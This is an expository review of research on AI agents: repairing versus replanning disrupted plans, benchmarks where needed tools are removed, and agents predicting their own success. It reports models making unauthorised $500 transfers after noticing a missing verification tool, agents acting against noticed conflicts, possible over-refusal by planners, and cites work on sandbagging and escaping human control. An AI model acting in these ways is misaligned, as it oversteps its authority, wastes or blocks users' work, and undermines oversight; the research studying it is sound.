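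This can change whether the agent should repair or replan. If nobody minds changes to the trip, the agent should repair when fewer than four actions are damaged. In the single chain, repair is better only if one of the last three actions breaks. The two options tie if the fourth from last breaks, and replanning is better if one of the first eight does. In the three short chains, a break never damages more than four actions, so repair is always at least as good.

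The formula gives the worst case, because a substitute can keep a failure from affecting later steps. If another flight reaches Rome at about the same time, the hotel and museum bookings can stay as they are.

### When measuring the damage is worthwhile

An agent may know that something has broken but not how much. It can find out by testing its tools or checking the rest of the plan against the new state, but this takes time and computation. Tewari proves that measuring the damage has value only if the result could change the agent's choice.

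Suppose each change to the group trip costs other people $2, and the damage is equally likely to affect two actions or ten. Repair would cost $7 for two actions and $35 for ten, while replanning would cost $28 in both cases. If the agent can't measure the damage first, its best choice is to repair, at an average cost of $21. If it can, it will repair when two actions are affected and replan when ten are, for an average of $17.50. Measuring is therefore worth up to $3.50. If the damage affected either two actions or six, repair would be cheaper in both cases ($7 or $21), so measuring would be worth nothing even though the agent didn't know how many actions were affected.

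By the same reasoning, an agent that can expect every disruption to be severe may as well replan each time without measuring. This holds only if replanning is better than giving up and the agent can make a sound new plan without the information that measuring would have provided. An agent that doesn't know the refund tool is gone may include it in the new plan too, so in practice replanning often involves some diagnosis.

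### A test on disrupted trips

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of revising a plan on 700 travel itineraries. In 500 of them, one flight, hotel or attraction became unavailable, and 125 of these had no solution because the disruption conflicted with a required hotel. In the other 200, two or three bookings failed at once, but all had a solution.

The replanner used a language model to extract the customer's requirements and a constraint solver to build a new itinerary. The repair program, IPyHOPPER, used no language model. It arranged the itinerary as a tree of tasks and subtasks, reworked the task that contained the failed booking, and moved up to a larger task if that didn't work. In the third method, a language model edited the itinerary by adding, replacing or deleting items. For single disruptions, correctly refusing an impossible case counts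 as a success.

| Method | Language model | Success, one disruption | Success, several disruptions | Bookings kept, one / several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0% | 93.0% | 65% / 57% |
| Replanning | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.6% | 85.5% | 65% / 57% |
| Replanning | Qwen 3.8 Flash | 91.0% | 84.0% | 65% / 57% |
| Repair | none | 96.8% | 89.0% | 93% / 87% |
| Editing | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.8% | 67.0% | 93% / 86% |
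| Editing | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6% | 75.5% | 92% / 87% |
| Editing | Qwen 3.8 Flash | 67.0% | 67.0% | 92% / 86% |

Repair and the best replanner nearly tied on single disruptions, with 484 and 485 successes out of 500. The replanner did better on several disruptions at once, with 186 successes out of 200 to repair's 178. The repair program hit its five-minute time limit in 12 of its 22 failures there, so a longer limit might have narrowed the gap.

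Repair kept much more of the itinerary than replanning did. On the 346 single-disruption trips that both methods fixed, repair changed one item on average and replanning changed 6.8. However, the replanner had no instruction to stay close to the old itinerary, and it might have kept more with one.

Including impossible trips changed the ranking of some methods. With DeepSeek, the replanner fixed 338 of the 375 solvable single disruptions and the editor fixed 318. But the editor correctly refused all 125 impossible trips, while the replanner correctly refused only 85, which put the editor ahead overall. Yuan and colleagues counted a refusal as correct only if the method recognised the conflict, not if it ran out of time. All the impossible trips involved the same kind of hotel conflict, so these refusal rates may not apply to a missing tool or a withdrawn permission.

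### How well the model fits

Tewari proves the results about thresholds, spreading damage and diagnosis mathematically, so they hold whenever their assumptions are true. Tewari ran a separate program that checked the main threshold results on thousands of randomly generated cases and found no violations. This check tests the algebra but can't show whether real agents meet the assumptions.

Tewari's model assumes that repairing slight damage takes almost no effort, which already looks doubtful for language models. When Yuan and colleagues tested Gemini on single disruptions, the editor used about 23,500 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per trip, while the replanner used about 1,400. The editor's successful repairs changed only about one item. For an agent with that editor, replanning would take less computation even after the smallest disruption, and the main reason to edit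 would be to preserve the customer's bookings.

The published data fit the model only loosely. Tewari compares it with the results of Fox and colleagues and of Yuan and colleagues but estimates no parameters from either. The model already assumes that repair changes less of a plan than replanning does, so finding this in the data doesn't test its predictions. A better test is the finding that replanning did best when several bookings failed at once and the replanner was strong, as the model suggests it would. Still, that lead was eight trips out of 200, and Yuan and colleagues warn that their methods differed in feedback and budgets as well as in strategy.

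### How often to reconsider

The cases so far assume the agent knows something is wrong. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff studied how often an agent should stop to reconsider its plan. In their simulation, holes appear and disappear on a grid, and an agent earns points by reaching them in time. A *bold* agent finishes its current plan before reconsidering, while a *cautious* agent reconsiders at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when the grid changed quickly, because bold ones kept heading for holes that had disappeared.

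An agent can also check often but replan rarely, as PLANEX did. This suits an agent for which checking takes much less work than planning, such as one that can read its current permissions with a single call.

Tewari also models repeated disruptions, where the plan still works but gets gradually worse. If every revision carries a penalty, the agent should tolerate some decline before revising the plan. Tewari assumes that each repair also makes the plan a little more awkward to run, so after enough repairs it can be better to start again. In 22 of 25 simulated settings, the best policy tolerated more decline when disruptions were more frequent, because a newly repaired plan would soon be out of date too.

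Tewari's agent faces a different problem from Kinny and Georgeff's agents, which is why this result seems to conflict with their finding that fast change favours caution. Kinny and Georgeff's agents had to spend time checking whether their plans were still good, and a plan to reach a vanished hole was worthless. Tewari's agent already knows how much worse its plan has become and can still carry it out. When flights are changing quickly, the travel agent should therefore check often that the seat is still free and that it still has permission to pay, but it shouldn't rebook every time a slightly better flight appears.

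## Benchmarks that remove the tools a task needs

Planning theory covers what an agent should do once it knows a tool is missing, but a language model first has to notice that it is missing. Researchers test this by removing a necessary tool from a task that agents can otherwise complete and checking whether the agents stop.

Making sure that a task has become impossible is hard. ToolBeHonest, a benchmark from 2024, had experts inspect each task and mark what was missing. *AgentAbstain* reports that leading models scored only 37–45% at recognising ToolBeHonest's unsolvable tasks. Also in 2024, Yang and colleagues altered tasks automatically by adding tools, swapping them for similar ones, or cutting information from the user's request. An agent might still find another way to finish an altered task, so people had to pick out the tasks that were truly impossible.

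### How FeasiGen decides what to remove

In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues automated most of this work with a program called FeasiGen, which starts from a task with a fixed list of tools.

1. Three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) attempt the task.
2. FeasiGen keeps the successful runs and lists the tools that each one used.
3. It finds the tools that appear on every list.
4. It removes all of those tools from the task.

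Suppose two models both look up the travel customer's order and refund it, and one of them also sends the customer a message. FeasiGen removes the look-up and refund tools, because both models used them, and leaves the messaging tool.

FeasiGen produced 1,036 impossible tasks from 2,327 tasks in four existing benchmarks. 445 came from BFCL, 300 from StableToolBench and 184 from API-Bank, which all test how well models call functions. The other 107 came from tau-bench, where agents serve the customers of a shop and an airline.

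Unlike a planner's certificate, this method doesn't prove that a task is impossible, because three successful runs that all used a tool show only that three models chose it. Two people with experience building agents therefore checked 283 tasks for any remaining tool that could do the job, and confirmed that 268 (94.7%) were impossible. In eight of the other 15, another tool could replace the missing one. In two, the request already contained the information the missing tool would have looked up. The annotators gave no clear reason for the last five.

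If that sample is typical, about 55 of the 1,036 tasks are actually possible, and an agent that carries on with one of them is marked wrong for a correct decision. These mislabelled tasks matter most for the best models. GPT-5.5 carried on with 223 tasks, so they could account for up to a quarter of its apparent errors.

The number of tau-bench tasks is also puzzling. Cheng and colleagues write that they kept only tasks that all three models completed, which left 107 of tau-bench's 165. Yet in their results GPT-5.5 completed only 19.4% of the original tau-bench tasks, or about 32. Cheng and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the runs used to build the benchmark may have had a different prompt or allowed several attempts.

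### How often agents carry on

Cheng and colleagues then tested nine models. The averages below weight the four source benchmarks equally. The last column compares the tokens a model used when it stopped with those it used when it carried on and failed.

| Model | False continue rate | On tau-bench only | Success on original tasks | Tokens: stopped / failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 35.5% | 51.1% | 1,300 / 6,000 |
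| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 25.2% | 50.1% | 1,700 / 3,900 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.7% | 67.3% | 59.0% | 2,700 / 7,200 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.9% | 78.5% | 59.2% | 3,600 / 9,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 93.5% | 59.6% | 3,000 / 8,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.4% | 99.1% | 56.5% | 3,800 / 10,300 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 86.0% | 58.0% | 2,400 / 8,700 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 61.1% | 91.6% | 58.4% | 2,500 / 8,600 |
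| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 97.2% | 57.9% | 1,800 / 8,900 |

Even the best model carried on with almost a quarter of the impossible tasks. Most models did worst on tau-bench, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash stopped on only one task out of 107. Cheng and colleagues suggest that tau-bench's longer chains of tool calls make a missing tool harder to spot. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks also have known faults, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies.

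On average, runs in which a model failed to stop used between 2.3 and 5 times as many tokens as runs in which it stopped. The two averages come from different tasks, because a model either stopped on a task or didn't. If models tend to carry on with the more complicated tasks, the complexity of those tasks explains part of the difference. The amounts are also small because no run lasted more than ten turns, and an agent on a longer job could waste far more tokens.

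Larger models weren't reliably better. In the Qwen3.5 family the largest model did best and the smallest did worst, but the 27B model beat two larger ones. In the older Llama 3.1 family, the false continue rate rose by 29.3% from the 70B model to the 405B one.

Reasoning before answering lowered the false continue rate by 14.6 percentage points for both Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-122B, but raised it from 40.0% to 44.7% for Qwen3.5-397B. The largest model tended to suggest outside services the user could try when reasoning was on, and was more likely to reply briefly that it had no suitable tool when reasoning was off.

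That difference depends partly on FeasiGen's scoring, which counts a run as stopped only if the final response contains the word STOP or an equivalent statement that the task can't be done. A model that calls no tools and recommends another service may therefore count as continuing. Among the Llama 405B runs that called no tools, only 63–76% ended in an explicit refusal. For the travel company, a vague answer is much less serious than booking a seat before discovering that the refund is impossible, but both count equally in the false continue rate.

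### Right answers to impossible tasks

Some models gave correct answers to tasks that were supposed to be impossible. Cheng and colleagues examined 100 such cases and found that in 91 the model had answered without calling any of the required tools. They suspect that the models had memorised answers from public benchmarks during training. Some of the questions may also have been easy enough to answer without a tool.

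Either way, the models broke the prompt's rule against replacing a missing tool with their own knowledge or working around the gap with unrelated tools. But a model that does a sum without a calculator hasn't misjudged its abilities in the way that a model has when it promises a refund, which it can't issue using memorised knowledge alone.

The paper doesn't make clear how common these correct answers were. It has a table of impossible tasks that each model "correctly completed", but for every model and source benchmark, the count equals the number of tasks on which the model carried on. If the table were literally correct, no model that carried on would ever have failed, which contradicts the paper's figures for tokens used in failed attempts. The table probably counts all false continuations, whether or not the answers were correct.

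### Giving the decision to a separate planner

Cheng and colleagues also divided the work between two models. A planner broke the task into steps and identified what each step needed, and an executor carried out the plan. According to the paper's introduction, this reduced the average false continue rate from 54.6% to 17.5%.

The 54.6% is for DeepSeek-V4-Pro working alone, and the 17.5% is for DeepSeek-V4-Pro carrying out plans made by GPT-5.5. Neither is an average over the models tested. GPT-5.5 had a rate of 23.5% on its own, so much of the improvement could have come from letting a better model decide whether the task was possible. Comparing each planner with the same model working alone shows more clearly what separating planning from execution adds.

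| Planner | Working alone | Planning for another model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 12.6–17.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 15.8–19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 2.6–4.1% |

Every model let through fewer impossible tasks as a planner than it did alone, and the two that were worst alone became the best planners. Cheng and colleagues favour the explanation that a planner has to list the capabilities a task needs before any tool is called, so it finds a missing capability sooner.

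Another possibility is that some planners reject too many tasks. Cheng and colleagues ran the pairs only on impossible tasks, so a planner that rejected everything would have scored a perfect 0%. Their combined score for each pair adds the pair's correct stops to the executor's successes when working alone, which assumes that the planner never blocks a possible task. Until someone runs the pairs on possible tasks, the 2.6% isn't enough to conclude that Qwen3.5-122B judges feasibility well.

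### Whether cautious models refuse too much

The same doubt applies to the single models, because neither the main text nor the appendices give a false stop rate. The success rates do set an upper limit on it. A wrongly refused task can't be a success, so a model's false stop rate can't be higher than its failure rate on possible tasks.

On BFCL, GPT-5.5 completed 83.3% of the possible tasks, so it wrongly stopped on at most 16.7%. It stopped on 76.2% of the impossible tasks, so it clearly distinguished the two. On tau-bench, it completed only 19.4% of the possible tasks, so its false stop rate could be anywhere from zero to 80.6%. GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest false continue rates of the nine models, but also the lowest success rates. Either excessive refusal or weaker tool use would produce this pattern.

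*AgentAbstain* offers better evidence because it gives each model two versions of a task, one with the necessary tool and one without. Of its eight reasons for holding back, models found missing tools the easiest to handle. On average, they handled both versions correctly in 67% of these pairs, compared with 28% when the available information was contradictory. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.7% on missing tools, GPT-5.5 scored 75.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 55.6%. GPT-5.5 also beat DeepSeek V4 Pro in FeasiGen, and its lead here makes it less likely that it did so only by refusing more. Each category has 30 to 39 pairs and each model tried them once, so small differences could be due to chance.

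In another category, the tool stays on the agent's list but returns an error whenever the agent calls it, which is closer to the problem of an outdated tool list. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.2% on these pairs, and GPT-5.5 scored 76.1%. An agent that is good at noticing when a tool is missing from its list may still be poor at recognising that a listed tool no longer works.

An agent may also notice a problem and carry on anyway. In one simulated task, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a verification tool was missing, then made unauthorised $500 transfers. In the categories where the reason to stop emerges only during the task, 74% of failures happened after that reason had appeared in a tool's output.

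### How much the prompt contributes

FeasiGen always instructs agents to check their tools first, so its results don't show how often agents would check without a reminder. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested models with and without such an instruction. Each model received a screenshot and a request, then chose the next action, such as clicking a button or ending the task. Some requests contradicted themselves, such as a request to save a file by pressing delete. Others conflicted with the screen, such as a request to click the red button when every button was blue. In both cases, the correct action was to end the task.

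| Model | Correct stops on screen conflicts, without / with instruction | Success on possible tasks, without / with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% / 48.4% | 76.2% / 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.5% / 42.2% | 69.7% / 67.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.4% / 36.6% | 77.4% / 76.6% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 2.0% / 4.0% | 74.6% / 73.8% |

A short instruction made GPT-5 stop on nearly half of the conflicts instead of almost none, without reducing its performance on possible tasks. FeasiGen's false continue rates would therefore probably be higher under an ordinary prompt. The instruction made little difference to UI-Venus, a model specialised for operating screens, so developers can't assume it will work for every agent.

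Some models described the conflict in their reasoning and then clicked anyway. Huang and colleagues addressed this by measuring how a model's internal activity differed between possible and impossible requests. When they detected the pattern for an impossible request, they altered the activity to push the model towards ending the task. With both this change and the instruction, Qwen3-VL-32B stopped correctly on 71.4% of screen conflicts, and its success on possible tasks was still 76.4%. Evidently, the model's internal activity contained information about the conflict that often didn't affect what it did.

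FeasiGen simplifies the problem in other ways too. It removes every tool that the successful runs had in common, which may leave a more obvious gap than removing one would. In the sample that people checked, it removed several tools in 96 cases and one tool in the other 187. The agent can't add tools, whereas some real agents can search for new ones or write their own. FeasiGen also removes the tools before the agent starts, so the agent has no earlier tool list that could become outdated. *AgentAbstain* has a similar limitation, because nothing outside the agent changes its environment during a task.

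### Impossible requests in computer-use benchmarks

An agent that operates a computer through its screen may have every tool it needs and still get an impossible request, such as filling in a field that isn't on the form. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected moments like this from earlier benchmarks. They saved everything the agent could see just before the decision, gave it to various models and asked each for the next action. Every model faced the same situation, but the method couldn't show whether a model that chose badly would have detected its mistake a step later.

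Another model, o4-mini, then judged the answers. It counted an action as a hallucination if, for example, the agent clicked a button that didn't exist. If the agent kept searching without inventing something or reporting the problem, the judge put the action in a middle category. On unachievable goals, GPT-4o hallucinated in 59.3% of cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 45.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 41.2%. These rates are approximate because the judge agreed with human annotators only about 76% of the time. Zhang and colleagues chose moments where agents were likely to go wrong, so the rates don't estimate how often agents hallucinate in ordinary use. All the models they tested date from 2024 or 2025.

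OSWorld is a popular benchmark of tasks on a Linux computer. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that about 8% of the benchmark's 361 tasks are impossible by design, usually because the application lacks the feature the user wants. The agent should report these tasks as infeasible.

*Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), by XLANG Lab, which makes OSWorld, reports that some of these labels were wrong. One task, to customise the background of the code editor VS Code, was marked as infeasible, but agents could do it by installing an extension. In other cases, agents succeeded by combining several applications. XLANG Lab responded partly by adding restrictions to some tasks, such as "using only built-in features". A prompt in *CURA* (2026) includes a similar rule that a task can count as infeasible even if an agent could complete it by writing code. An agent that follows this rule will score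 better on the benchmark, but a user who just wants a new background might prefer the extension.

OSWorld tasks can also change after someone has labelled them. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% rely on live websites, and changes to those sites may make a task harder or impossible. For example, XLANG Lab found that speedtest.net had removed the export feature that one task required, so the task's "feasible" label was out of date. An agent's own judgement of feasibility can become outdated in the same way.

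Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* for August 2026 lists the top agent at 90.2%, above the human score of about 72% in the original study. This overall score doesn't show how well the agent recognises infeasible tasks, because an agent could fail every one of them and still score about 92%. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has longer tasks, some of which change while the agent is working, and the best agent in its June results completed only 20.6% of all tasks. That score doesn't separate judging feasibility from doing the work either.

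Other benchmarks score refusals separately. In *MEGA-GUI* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether instructions from a version of OSWorld were possible; 54 were impossible and 510 were possible. The method that caught the most impossible instructions found 78.0% of them, but there was a trade-off between catching these and wrongly rejecting possible ones. *VenusBench-Mobile* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, gives credit only if the agent refuses and gives the right reason. FeasiGen prompts the agent for a reason but accepts any STOP, so an agent that stops because it misread the task gets the same credit as one that noticed a tool was missing.

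### Newer models

Developers have already replaced several of the models in these tests. The published FeasiGen results cover GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen3.5, while Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* lists GPT-6 Astra, Qwen 3.8 Max and Claude Opus 5.5, a successor to the Claude model that helped build FeasiGen.

Newer models are not always better at noticing missing tools. On the missing-tool pairs in *AgentAbstain*, OpenAI's score fell from 72.8% with GPT-5 to 40.5% with GPT-5.1, then recovered over later releases to 75.4% with GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's score fell from 75.4% with V3.2 to 55.6% with V4 Pro, even though V4 Pro was better at completing possible tasks across the whole benchmark. A company that upgrades its agent's model should therefore repeat the test with its own tools and include some tasks that are still possible.

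## Experiments in which agents predict their own success

Asking an agent to estimate its chance of success covers every kind of obstacle at once, including the limits of its own ability, while a benchmark that removes a tool tests whether the agent notices only one kind. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) began this line of research by measuring whether a model could predict which questions it would answer correctly. This prediction is called P(IK), for "probability that I know". Later researchers asked agents to predict their success on tasks that take many steps. These agents usually expect to succeed far more often than they do, and their estimates are only somewhat better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they will complete from the ones they will fail.

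### Predicting short coding tasks

Barkan and colleagues started with 1,140 short Python tasks from the benchmark BigCodeBench. They showed each model a task, told it not to solve it, and asked for the probability that it would succeed in a single attempt. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would have very serious consequences. Separately, they had the model attempt the task.

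The experiments used Llama, GPT and Claude models, with hidden reasoning switched off in those that reason before replying. Otherwise, a model might have solved the whole task before giving its estimate, and the estimate would not have been a prediction.

Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail, as measured by AUROC. More capable Llama and GPT models were not consistently better on either measure. In the Claude family, more capable models were less overconfident and tended to have a higher AUROC, but most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. A model's score on ordinary benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to how well it predicts its own success.

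### Nine contracts at a dollar each

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine contracts. Each contract was a coding task that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The model estimated its chance of success on each contract and decided whether to accept or decline it. It could see all its earlier contracts and their results.

The tasks came from two groups: 271 that every model in the original line-up had solved, and 193 that none had. Barkan and colleagues used every possible sequence of solvable and unsolvable tasks in nine places, which makes 2⁹ = 512 trials. Half of all the contracts were solvable, so a model that accepted everything would break even. A model that always knew which tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract. In general, the expected profit per contract in dollars is

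½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

Suppose a model accepts 95% of the solvable tasks and 90% of the unsolvable ones, and earns 2.5 cents per contract. If it becomes stricter and accepts 65% of the solvable tasks and 35% of the unsolvable ones, it earns 15 cents. It can do this without changing how it ranks the tasks, by requiring a higher estimated chance of success before accepting one.

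By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of what it was offered, and its profits rose even though its AUROC did not improve. GPT-4.1 kept accepting about as many contracts as before and made almost no profit. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn much more, mostly by declining more contracts.

All the models remained overconfident. On the ninth contract, their average stated chance of success was still above 50%, although they could solve only half the tasks. A model learned the result of a contract only if it accepted, so it never found out when it had declined a task it could have solved, which made that kind of error hard to correct.

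### Reasonable choices from wrong estimates

A model might wrongly accept a contract because its estimate was bad or because it ignored a good one. To distinguish these causes, Barkan and colleagues tested whether each model behaved as if it had a threshold, accepting contracts with estimates above it and declining the rest. They let the threshold vary with the model's profit so far, choosing the one that best matched its decisions at each level of profit. Nearly all the decisions were consistent with these thresholds.

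They then worked out how much each model seemed to value gains and losses. At the threshold *p*, accepting and declining should be equally attractive. If *u*(*w*) is the value the model puts on having a profit of *w* dollars, this means

*p* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*)

Suppose a model that has made no profit so far accepts only when it estimates its chance of success at above 60%. Let *u* be the value it places on a profit, with *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1 for a $1 profit. At 60% the model is indifferent between accepting and declining, so 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × *u*(−1) = 0. This gives *u*(−1) = −1.5, which means the model treats losing a dollar as 1.5 times as bad as gaining a dollar is good. All the models were cautious in this way, and all preferred more money to less, as a rational decision-maker would.

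The choices were therefore roughly rational given the estimates, but the estimates were too high. Suppose the same model assigns an 80% chance to a group of contracts but can complete only half of them. Accepting them seems sensible because it expects to gain 60 cents on each, but its actual expected gain is zero.

Caution also explains how a small change in confidence could change behaviour a lot. If most of a model's estimates are between 75% and 85% and its threshold for accepting a contract is 70%, lowering every estimate by ten points makes it decline about half the contracts it used to accept. The model's choices can then improve a lot while its stated probabilities remain much too high.

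The evidence for rationality is weaker for models that accepted nearly all their contracts than for those that declined many. If a model accepts 95% of its contracts, a very low threshold will match at least 95% of its decisions, whatever its estimates are. The models also wrote the estimate and then the decision in the same reply, which may have encouraged them to make the two consistent. The result also doesn't show that an agent would consult its estimate if nobody asked for one.

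If an agent bases its decisions on its estimates of success, better estimates will make it more effective at whatever it is trying to do, including causing harm. Barkan, Black and Sourbut discuss this in *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (2025), a companion post about how models might acquire resources, deliberately underperform on tests or escape human control. All of these are easier for an agent that can tell which actions will fail. A criminal using an agent would also benefit from this ability. Barkan and colleagues think poor self-prediction limited these risks in the models they tested, but warn that self-prediction could improve quickly.

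### Estimates after every tool call

Barkan and colleagues tested whether agents judge their chances of success better once they have started work. They ran ten models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent fixes reported problems in existing software. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, and after each one it had to estimate its chance of eventually succeeding. The researchers told it in the prompt that the accuracy of these estimates mattered more than fixing the problem.

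All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. For only four of the ten models, the estimates made after submitting the work had a significantly higher AUROC than those made after the first tool call.

The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and then fell below where it started. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete, which separated these from the failures. But it also rose, more slowly, on the tasks they were failing, which made the two groups harder to tell apart. Models that reasoned before replying did no better than the others.

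This is a problem for a simple safeguard in which an agent stops when its confidence drops too low. A Sonnet model's confidence would tend to rise during a task it was going to fail, so the safeguard would become less likely to stop the model as the wasted work added up.

### Asking before, during and after

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a solution changes 107 lines of code on average. One agent did the work and a separate agent, built on the same model, estimated its chance of success. When estimating before the work began, the second agent could read the code but not run or change it. When estimating afterwards, it could also see the proposed solution. In a third version, the researchers prompted it to look for bugs in the solution before giving an estimate.

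| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

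The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. They are wide because each model completed only 22 to 35 of the tasks, and almost all the intervals include 0.5, the score for guessing. The evidence of overconfidence is much clearer. Before starting, Gemini estimated its chance of success at 99% on average, so its estimates could hardly differ between easy and hard tasks.

Estimates made before the work had a slightly higher AUROC than ordinary estimates made afterwards for all three models, although the agent had less information, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution reassures the agent and distracts it from how hard the task was. In one case, an agent gave itself a 45% chance of adding a new setting to a web browser, because it would have to know an exact name used in other software. It raised its estimate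 to 82% after seeing a neat solution, but that solution failed.

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates when the work was 25%, 50% and 75% done. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, ending below its actual success rate of 27%. The estimates fell by similar amounts on successes and failures, and Claude's AUROC, which measures how well they separate the two, dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. Claude was overconfident by only ten points at the halfway mark because its estimates had fallen overall, even though they were getting worse at separating successes from failures.

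Confidence rose during the work for Barkan and colleagues' Sonnet models and fell for Kaddour and colleagues' Claude model. The two experiments used different tasks and models. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment the working agent judged itself, while in Kaddour and colleagues' a separate agent, prompted to look for signs of confusion, read the record. Whether confidence rises or falls may therefore depend more on the set-up than on how the task is going.

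Agents can judge finished work better in some other settings. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) asked five models for their confidence after every step of research tasks, such as tracking down an obscure person online. The average AUROC was 0.85 at the end. Halfway through, it was at most 0.60, and the models' average confidence was 77%, compared with a success rate of 31%. The paper explains the weaker early estimates by showing that agents often switch between lines of search, so an early estimate may concern a lead the agent later drops. On command-line tasks, where agents changed direction less, the halfway AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78.

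The final score on research tasks was high, but the scores in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment were near chance. One likely reason is that finding a person who matches every clue is strong evidence that the answer is right, whereas code can look correct and still fail a test the agent has never seen.

### Why looking for bugs helped

The bug-finding prompt reduced overconfidence for all three models. The agents may have found real faults and lowered their estimates mainly for bad solutions, or the prompt may have lowered their estimates for good and bad solutions alike.

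The second explanation fits GPT, whose estimates fell by 11 points on successful solutions and 12 points on failed ones. A nearly uniform drop reduces overconfidence without better separating successes from failures, and GPT's AUROC did not improve.

An operator could get the same benefit without the prompt by correcting the agent's estimates afterwards. Kaddour and colleagues tried this with *Platt scaling*, which fits a curve from stated probabilities to actual results. They grouped similar estimates and averaged the gaps between the stated and actual success rates. The average gap was 0.30 with the bug-finding prompt and 0.01 with the correction. The corrected estimates would still be of little help in choosing between tasks, because when an agent can barely tell successes from failures, a good correction gives nearly every task the same estimate, here about 35%.

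The prompt may have helped the other two models find real faults. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8, though with so few tasks these differences could be due to chance (*p* = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude). In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line fix meant to make a library website return an extra identifier. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out and gave 25%, and the fix did fail. The bug-finding review also cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

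### Whether the estimate is about the agent itself

An agent that predicts its success better than chance may know something about itself, or it may just recognise hard tasks. The contracts experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it used only tasks that all the original models solved or all of them failed. An agent could have earned the full profit just by judging well which tasks are hard for models in general.

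*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how 12 model set-ups behaved in nine evaluations. Most of these tested conduct, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. The study then showed each model the exact test questions and asked it to predict its own rates in different situations. Predictions were scored by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

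The models' predictions of their own behaviour scored 0.24. When Blandfort and Pawar asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", the answers scored 0.28. The average of what other models said about themselves predicted a model's behaviour best, with a score of 0.35.

That last comparison slightly favours the averaged answers, because averaging cancels out some individual errors. The question about AI agents in general avoids this problem, since it also uses a single model's answer, and it did just as well. Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour. The answers matched the model's own behaviour only slightly better than that of other models (0.27 versus 0.25).

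One of the nine evaluations measured ability, as the rate of correct answers in different academic subjects. Models' predictions of their own results had a correlation of 0.43 with the actual results. The average of other models' predictions about themselves reached 0.62, and the other models' actual scores reached 0.83. The subjects that were hard for one model were mostly hard for the others, and Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to one model. Self-knowledge could therefore add very little, so its absence here is weaker evidence than it would be on tasks where models differ.

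Agents' success rates differ greatly on some tasks. In an example from Suvarna and colleagues, two models gave the same estimate of their own success on a task that only one of them ever solved. An estimate based only on a task's general difficulty can't reflect that difference.

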